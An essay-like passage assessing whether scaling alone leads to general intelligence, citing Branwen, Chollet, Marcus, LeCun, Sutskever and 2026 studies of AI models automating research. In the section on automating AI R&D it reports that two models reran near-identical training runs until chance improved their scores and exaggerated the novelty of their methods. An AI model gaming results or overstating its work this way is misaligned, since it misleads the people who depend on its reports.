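
Branwen admits that before GPT-3 this argument "never struck me as convincing". It resembles proofs that some algorithm can solve every problem, given a computer larger than the universe. A network that predicted text perfectly might have to be intelligent, but it doesn't follow that training will ever produce one. There might not be enough text in the world, the networks might have to be impossibly large, or the architecture might be incapable of abstraction. A model might also keep absorbing facts indefinitely without learning to reason.

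Branwen set these doubts aside because GPT-3 worked. Its success is good reason to think that none of the obstacles blocked progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but any of them could block it at larger scales. Branwen also knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively, or who could say what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do.

### Were the cases chosen because they succeeded?

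People remember these four systems because they worked, so their success doesn't show how often scaling works. If labs had attempted twenty ambitious training runs in those years and only one in five had succeeded, there would still be four successes to write about. Some attempts did fail. Widening StyleGAN 2 made its images worse, and the first attempt to double BigGAN's depth also reduced image quality.

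The best reply is that researchers have made successful predictions before they knew the result, which selection can't explain. Yan and colleagues forecast the accuracy of a larger pixel model almost exactly. GPT-3's loss also continued the trend from smaller models, although Branwen had suspected from other large language models that the curve was starting to bend. But most of these successes are forecasts of loss or of scores on familiar tests.

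*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* presents Branwen's forecasts of May 2022 with notes from 2025. Branwen expected video generation to be the next success, and it was. Branwen later judged the prediction that neural networks would take over the analysis of tabular data "largely true". Two forecasts that matter more for general intelligence were still unresolved in 2025. Branwen had expected continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, to come naturally with scale. According to the 2025 note, research supported this, but nobody was using continual learning in practice. Branwen had also hoped for a larger version of Gato, a DeepMind model that performed many kinds of task, but DeepMind switched to Gemini before anyone found out whether scaling Gato would work.

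### What counts as scale?

BigGAN's developers enlarged the batches and the network, while DeepMind added agents to AlphaStar's league. Someone who thinks scale is sufficient can reply that these are all ways of using more computation, which is what Sutton's argument is about. But how developers use computation matters a great deal. Rerun beat OpenAI Five with a fifth of the computation, and image researchers moved from GANs to diffusion models without properly comparing how well the two scaled.

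Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, questioned what counts as scaling in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. If someone finds a completely different way of training models, he asked, "is this scaling or is it just using your resources?" He thought the answer had become ambiguous. The strong hypothesis is close to unfalsifiable if every productive use of computation counts as scaling. If scaling means only enlarging a fixed recipe, developers have departed from it several times, most obviously by adding large amounts of reinforcement learning to pre-training.

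### Skill that practice can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to using games as evidence of progress towards general intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at one task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of the system's ability to learn.

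His example is a lookup table that, for each situation in a video game, finds the most similar stored situation and returns the action recorded there. With an unlimited supply of recorded situations, the table could master any video game, but adding data would not improve its ability to generalise. People assume that a chess champion's skill shows an ability to generalise because nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned efficiently. That reasoning doesn't apply to a program, which can play well without having learned efficiently.

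Chollet discusses OpenAI Five as a case of skill gained through a very large amount of training. It trained on 45,000 years of play, about 39,000 times the 10,000 hours that a dedicated player might put in, yet it could play with only a small share of the game's characters. Chollet also calls it "very brittle" because players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. This is partly right, since one team did beat it repeatedly in the public games, but the agent won nearly all of those games.

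Chollet allowed that deep learning might one day generalise better. He wrote that to demonstrate this, researchers would have to control for prior knowledge and practice, for example by using tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen. He proposed a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, from which ARC-AGI-3 is descended. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore much stronger evidence of generalisation than any victory at Dota 2, and it supports the strong hypothesis. However, developers can train on the published games, a weakness that Chollet had pointed out in earlier tests.

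His distinction between skill and efficient learning still matters for current models. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) measured how much language-model agents improve at games with experience, and what that learning costs. Across three games combined, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000 of learning cost per game. Claude Fable 5 gained 57, although it reached the highest final performance. In NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, Claude Opus 5.5 improved and the other five models showed no reliable gain. The per-dollar rates depend on what companies charge for their models and on fitted curves, so they are a poor guide to small differences. But the fivefold gap between Sol and Fable suggests that the most skilled model isn't necessarily the most efficient learner.

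### How much did people contribute?

Human data and design contributed to the success of the game-playing systems. A version of AlphaStar trained without human games lost to the easiest bots, and OpenAI Five relied on shaped rewards and hand-written rules. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar point about DeepMind's Go programs in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate, but it had a built-in tree search designed by people.

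A defender of the strong scaling hypothesis can accept the point about human data, because the hypothesis requires enough varied data but allows it to come from any source. Branwen compares people to cyanobacteria, the microbes that filled the early atmosphere with oxygen, because people constantly produce structured data that models can learn from.

Human design is harder to dismiss as a cause. Sutton would expect built-in knowledge to help only temporarily, and AlphaZero did without the human games that the original AlphaGo had learned from. But reinforcement learning for language models has brought back some of the human choices. Sutskever points out that developers didn't have to choose data for pre-training, because they used everything. For reinforcement learning they must decide which tasks a model should practise, and he has heard that all the companies have teams that build new training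 environments. He suspects that these teams take ideas from the public tests they want their models to do well on. Patel replied that this would mean the human researchers were the ones gaming the reward. To the extent that models need this guidance, the evidence favours the weak hypothesis.

### From one game to many tasks

Chollet noted in 2019 that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no applications outside board games. The usual reply is that the training method works in other domains even when the trained agent doesn't. For example, OpenAI used nearly the same transformer for text and images. Branwen adds the example of Dactyl, a robot hand that OpenAI trained on millions of random variations of a simulated world. Its network learned to test how the hand was behaving at the start of each run and adjust.

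This reply shows that one method can learn many tasks separately. The strong hypothesis requires a single system that can do many tasks and pick up new ones quickly. XLand and AdA were steps in that direction because DeepMind varied their training tasks widely, but neither worked outside its simulated world. Language models provide better evidence for the strong hypothesis.

### Marcus and LeCun

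Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) argued that deep learning needs too much data and transfers poorly to new situations. One of his examples was an agent that had mastered the Atari game Breakout but failed when researchers made small changes, such as raising the paddle. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and variables. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he added that scaling laws don't measure genuine comprehension and might stop holding, since they are observations rather than laws of nature.

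Progress since then has gone against that essay's title. Marcus's point about scaling laws is still correct, since a trend in loss does not guarantee that a model will gain a particular ability. His recommendation also has some support, because models that write and run programs, or check their proofs with software, combine neural networks with symbolic tools. However, the models learned to use these tools largely through training.

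In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that scaling up existing models would not be enough, because they turn everything into tokens, which suits text better than continuous signals such as video, and because they lack a good way to search for a course of action that achieves a goal. He instead proposed a system of separate modules, including one that predicts how the world will change and one that evaluates the predicted outcomes. The first module would predict abstract features instead of pixels.

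This is very close to the weak scaling hypothesis. Vision research by Yao and colleagues supports part of it, since predicting features gave better object recognition than predicting pixels. LeCun's doubts about planning have held up less well, because models that reason in tokens can now solve unfamiliar puzzle games. But these games are slow and turn-based, so success in them is weak evidence that the models could act in the physical world.

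### What the models of 2026 imply

In 2020, Branwen asked whether GPT-3 would lead to a model a hundred times larger, trained on text, video and robot data, that would form the core of a reinforcement learning agent practising thousands of tasks at once. In 2025, Branwen added the answer "Roughly, yes." Today's general-purpose models came from pre-training on an enormous amount of human text, followed by reinforcement learning on many tasks. Under Branwen's version of the weak hypothesis, they would instead have been assembled from separately designed copies of parts of the brain, so the strong hypothesis was more accurate on this point.

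These models now also prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. A model can't have memorised the proof of an open conjecture, so this is strong evidence against the view that large networks only repeat or slightly vary their training data. We would expect this result if general methods of reasoning had become the most efficient way to succeed on varied problems. But mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, because software can check many answers and proofs. Success there is weaker evidence about work where answers are hard to judge.

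Besides scaling models up, researchers had to work out how to train them to follow instructions and to reason at length before answering. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did much better at the same model size when it could keep its reasoning between moves. These facts support a modest version of the weak hypothesis, in which a few fairly simple inventions turn a scaled-up model into a capable one.

There is also no sign that progress has stopped. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. They also report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. These findings fit the strong hypothesis but can't confirm it, because developers have been improving their methods at the same time.

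### Sutskever's return to research

Branwen had named Sutskever as one of the people at OpenAI who truly believed in scaling, so his change of emphasis in 2025 attracted attention. Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, but pre-training data is finite. He expected that a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but didn't believe it would transform everything.

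His main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks current models resemble the first. Evolution might explain why teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement, but it can't easily explain why people learn mathematics and programming so efficiently. He therefore suspects that the brain uses some better principle of learning. His objection is close to Chollet's, although he had done much to make scaling succeed.

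Sutskever thinks new ideas can be developed with little computation. The network that began the deep learning boom in 2012 trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel answered that the transformer became important only because people tested it with more and more computation, and Sutskever agreed. His argument is therefore compatible with scale being necessary, which is part of both hypotheses.

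Sutskever also moderated his claim within days, clarifying that scaling would continue to bring improvements without stalling but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). His own company, Safe Superintelligence, has kept acquiring money and computing power. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported on new hardware in July, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company had raised $7 billion. Its ideas are not yet public, so outsiders cannot judge whether they supply what he thinks is missing.

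### Can scaled-up models invent what is missing?

If general intelligence needs new algorithms, AI systems might discover them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this at Epoch AI. The researchers gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked them to invent a technique for improving a language model after pre-training. For comparison, the researchers used a recent human technique that neither model had seen, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

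GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous count, and 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and both exaggerated in their reports how new their methods were. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training, scored higher by partly rebuilding the technique, but it still didn't match the human result.

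Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they describe progress as exceptionally fast. Their test covers only one invention, and it compares the models with a human technique that worked well enough to publish, which is a demanding standard because most human ideas also fail. Even so, the result supports the weak hypothesis for now, since it suggests that people still have to supply most of the new algorithms.

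Other research work shows a similar gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller trial by an Epoch researcher, models had failed every task.

AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* METR's guess that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and they now expect AI systems that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI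 in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

This is the most serious answer to Sutskever, although it doesn't show that he was wrong about the need for new ideas. Faster progress at Anthropic may come from better algorithms as well as larger training runs, and METR's estimate doesn't separate the two. If models later find such algorithms by themselves, scaled-up models would have made some of the new inventions that general intelligence requires. It would still depend on those inventions, as the weak hypothesis holds.
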